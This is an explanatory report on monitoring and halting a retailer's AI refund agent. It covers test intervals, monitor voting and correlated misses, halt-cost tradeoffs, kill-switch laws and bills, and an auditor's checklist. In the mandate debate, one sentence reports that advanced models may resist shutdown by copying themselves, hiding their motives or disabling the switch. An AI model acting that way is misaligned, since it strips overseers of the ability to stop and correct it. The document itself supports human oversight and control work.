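Industrial plants have a standard method for choosing a test interval. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 applies it to process plants such as refineries. Both call for proof tests, which are periodic tests designed to reveal hidden failures in a shutdown system. Engineers estimate how likely the system is to be broken when they need it:

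average chance of failure on demand ≈ failure rate × test interval / 2

The approximation divides by two because a failure can begin at any time between tests, so it stays hidden for half the interval on average. If the refund agent's hold develops one hidden failure every two years, the failure rate is 0.5 a year. Yearly tests then leave a 25% chance that the hold won't work when a decline comes, and monthly tests leave about 2%. The approximation slightly overstates this chance at long intervals. With a constant failure rate, the exact figure for yearly tests is 21%.

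For rarely needed systems, the lowest safety level in IEC 61508 requires a less than 10% chance of failing when needed, so the retailer would have to test the halt at least about every five months. Monthly drills are easy enough to run and would bring that chance well below 10%.

A test has to cover the whole chain to achieve this. Suppose the monthly test misses a fifth of hidden failures because it never sends a real payment, and only a full drill every two years finds those. The chance of failure on demand is then about 12%, nearly all of it from failures the monthly test misses.

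The formula also assumes that failures occur at a steady rate. Software usually breaks when someone changes it, so the retailer should test after each change as well as every month. It can replace the assumed failure rate with one calculated from its own drills. If 12 monthly drills find two broken holds, the rate is about two a year and the chance of failure on demand is about 8%.

### Voting and independence

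Refineries often fit three sensors and shut down when at least two detect a problem, which is called two-out-of-three voting. Suppose each of three monitors has a 10% chance of missing a decline and a 2% daily chance of a false alarm. If their errors are independent, at least two will miss the same decline 2.8% of the time. At least two will raise false alarms on the same day about once every 845 days, compared with once every 50 days for a single monitor.

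These gains shrink when the monitors share some mistakes and disappear when they share all of them. Three judges built on one language model are likely to accept the same bad excuse from a customer. Three different models that read the same trace can still make the same mistake, because a wrong price from the order database will look correct to all of them. If a fifth of each monitor's misses are common to all three, the vote misses about 4% of declines, and half of that comes from the common misses.

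The retailer can measure how often two monitors miss the same faults by testing both on the same 100 planted faults. If each monitor misses ten and their errors are independent, only about one fault should get past both. If eight get past both, the second monitor adds very little.

Voting suits monitors that detect the same problem. The refund agent's fault count and missing-lookup count detect partly different declines, so the retailer lets either one stop the agent.

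### The price of a mistaken halt and a late one

The best alarm line depends on what each kind of error costs. With three declines a year, each costing $4,800 per day of delay, the earlier detection delays and false-alarm rates give these yearly costs:

| Cost of one mistaken halt | Alarm at 13 faults | At 15 | At 17 | At 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | **$22,000** | $24,000 | $33,000 | $58,000 |
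| $1,000 | $39,000 | **$29,000** | $34,000 | $58,000 |
| $5,000 | $125,000 | $51,000 | **$39,000** | $58,000 |
| $50,000 | $1,091,000 | $300,000 | $88,000 | **$66,000** |

Under the retailer's rule, a mistaken hold costs about $485, made up of $400 for ten hours of grading a second sample at $40 an hour and $85 for 170 delayed requests at 50 cents each. At that cost, 15 is the cheapest line. If every alarm stopped the agent for a whole day, a mistaken stop would cost $2,600 for 40 hours of staff work and 2,000 delayed requests, and a line of 17 would be slightly cheaper than 15. The second sample saves more than it costs because it makes mistaken holds cheap enough to justify the lower line.

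The choice of line depends only on the ratio between the two costs. If a faulty refund lost $600 instead of $60, a mistaken halt could cost ten times as much before the retailer had reason to raise the line. The table also uses averages, so the retailer still has to check how often losses from a single decline would exceed the $15,000 allowance at its chosen line.

### What the law requires in December 2026

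The EU's AI Act applies its main duties to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Article 14 covers providers, the companies that develop such a system or sell it under their own name. They must design it so that people can monitor it, notice anomalies and use a stop button or similar procedure to halt it in a safe state.

Article 26 requires deployers, the organizations that use the system, to monitor its operation, keep its logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee it. If they have reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyze data on the system's performance throughout its life.

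The Act originally applied these duties from August 2, 2026. In May 2026, EU legislators agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027, for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. A retailer's refund agent is not among the listed uses, but an agent that interviews job applicants generally would be.

**In the US Congress**, the most detailed bill on stopping AI is H.R. 9917, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on July 23, and it is still in committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It covers a system only if the computing to develop it cost more than $100 million and the operator offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous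 year. The retailer would be exempt, but the supplier of its model might not be.

Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off all users or particular accounts, and shut the system down. They would have 15 days to report a covered incident, such as interference with a shutdown instruction or unintended behavior that kills ten people or causes $100 million in damage. After such an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day.

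The bill requires no leading indicators. Its closest provision would have the Secretary consider requiring graduated responses, such as slowing a model, disabling one capability or returning to an earlier version, when there is evidence of a credible risk. The Secretary could decide not to require them. The emergency power applies only after an incident has occurred. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not have covered the Hugging Face breach, which its sponsors cite as a reason for the bill. Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began in a test of an unreleased model.

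Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in advanced models sold in the United States, but leave its use to the companies. Kennedy tried to speed the bill through the Senate on September 16, but Senator Rand Paul objected (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, describes a House bill of the same name and the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have NIST develop standards and best practices for controlling agents. None of these bills is law.

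California already requires large developers of the most advanced AI models, called frontier models, to publish safety frameworks that describe their incident response. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent public threat, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. Governor Gavin Newsom's executive order of September 18, 2026, directs a state agency to convene experts and recommend changes to the law, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026). The proposals include a kill switch for frontier models, whose effectiveness an independent organization would continually verify. The order itself does not require companies to build one.

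Newsom's order revives an idea from a bill he vetoed in 2024, according to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026). Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that the recommendations, released on November 19, would let state officials order an immediate shutdown. The recommendations still need legislation. A separate law, SB 813, takes effect on January 1, 2027, and creates a framework for independent verification organizations, but the Office of Senator McNerney describes it as voluntary.

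Congress could also limit what states may require. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would bar states from adding new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, but a revised outline dated November 19 would preserve stronger state laws.

**NIST's AI Risk Management Framework**, published in 2023, is voluntary. It recommends monitoring AI systems in service and having people and mechanisms ready to override or deactivate a system that no longer performs as intended. Its safety measures also include real-time monitoring and response times. These recommendations are similar to the arrangement for the refund agent, but the framework sets no thresholds and leaves the choice of indicators to the operator.

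| Text | Whom it binds | Status | Monitoring | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Law, with later start dates | Design must allow it | Design must allow it |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Law, with later start dates | Required | Required when use poses a risk |
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Providers of high-risk systems | Law, with later start dates | Required throughout the system's life | Not covered |
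| California's September order | State agencies | In force | Recommendations only | Recommendations only |
| H.R. 9917 | The largest suppliers of AI systems | Bill in committee | Incident reports | Required |
| NIST framework | Nobody | Voluntary | Recommended | Recommended |

None of these texts requires an indicator that predicts harm. A deployer could satisfy the wording of Article 26 by monitoring loss figures that arrive two weeks late, so it may comply with the law and still stop its agent too late.

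### Arguments for and against a mandate

Supporters of H.R. 9917 argue that no US law guarantees that developers can stop their own models. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares the bill to brakes, which let cars go faster (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). He expects companies that can shut down their agents to win customers and deploy in riskier markets.

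If Beall is right, companies have a good reason to build the switch even without a law. The case for a mandate is stronger when someone other than the company bears the harm. The retailer loses its own money on a faulty refund, so it will want to stop the agent, but if a customer's address reaches a stranger, the customer bears most of the harm.

Paul objects that an open-ended mandate could reach search engines and medical software. The cost and revenue thresholds in H.R. 9917 address much of this objection, but they also exempt many operators whose agents could do serious damage. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* says that advanced models may resist a shutdown by copying themselves, hiding their motives or disabling the switch. Even a switch that the model cannot disable may not stop a copy running elsewhere.

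Shutdowns also affect people who did nothing wrong. McEachran warns that they could disrupt businesses around the world, and Feldgoise and colleagues expect broader interventions to cause more collateral damage. If the government shut down the supplier's model, the refund agent would stop even if it was working well. According to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, the Commerce Department has already used an export law to shut down two Anthropic models, so the retailer should rehearse losing its model without notice, whether or not Congress passes a bill.

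A legal duty to have a switch doesn't ensure that the switch works. H.R. 9917 requires the government to verify a shutdown after ordering one, but doesn't explicitly require regular tests beforehand. California's proposal for ongoing verification would address this better because it could reveal a broken switch before an emergency.

### What an auditor should ask to see

- The time allowance, the loss it is based on and the name of the person who approved it.
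- Replay results for past declines and quiet periods, including the declines that the alarm missed.
- A planted fault for every row of the halt rule, with the result.
- Timings from the latest live drill, up to the last action that completed.
- The date of the last test of each fallback, and every hidden failure found so far.
- The overlap between monitors' misses on the same planted faults.
- The costs of late and mistaken halts behind the current threshold.
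- The names of those who may stop and restart the agent, and a record of every alarm they overrode.
- The laws that apply to the operator, with their start dates, and its plan for losing the supplier's model.
- One halt that the auditor chooses and watches from start to finish.
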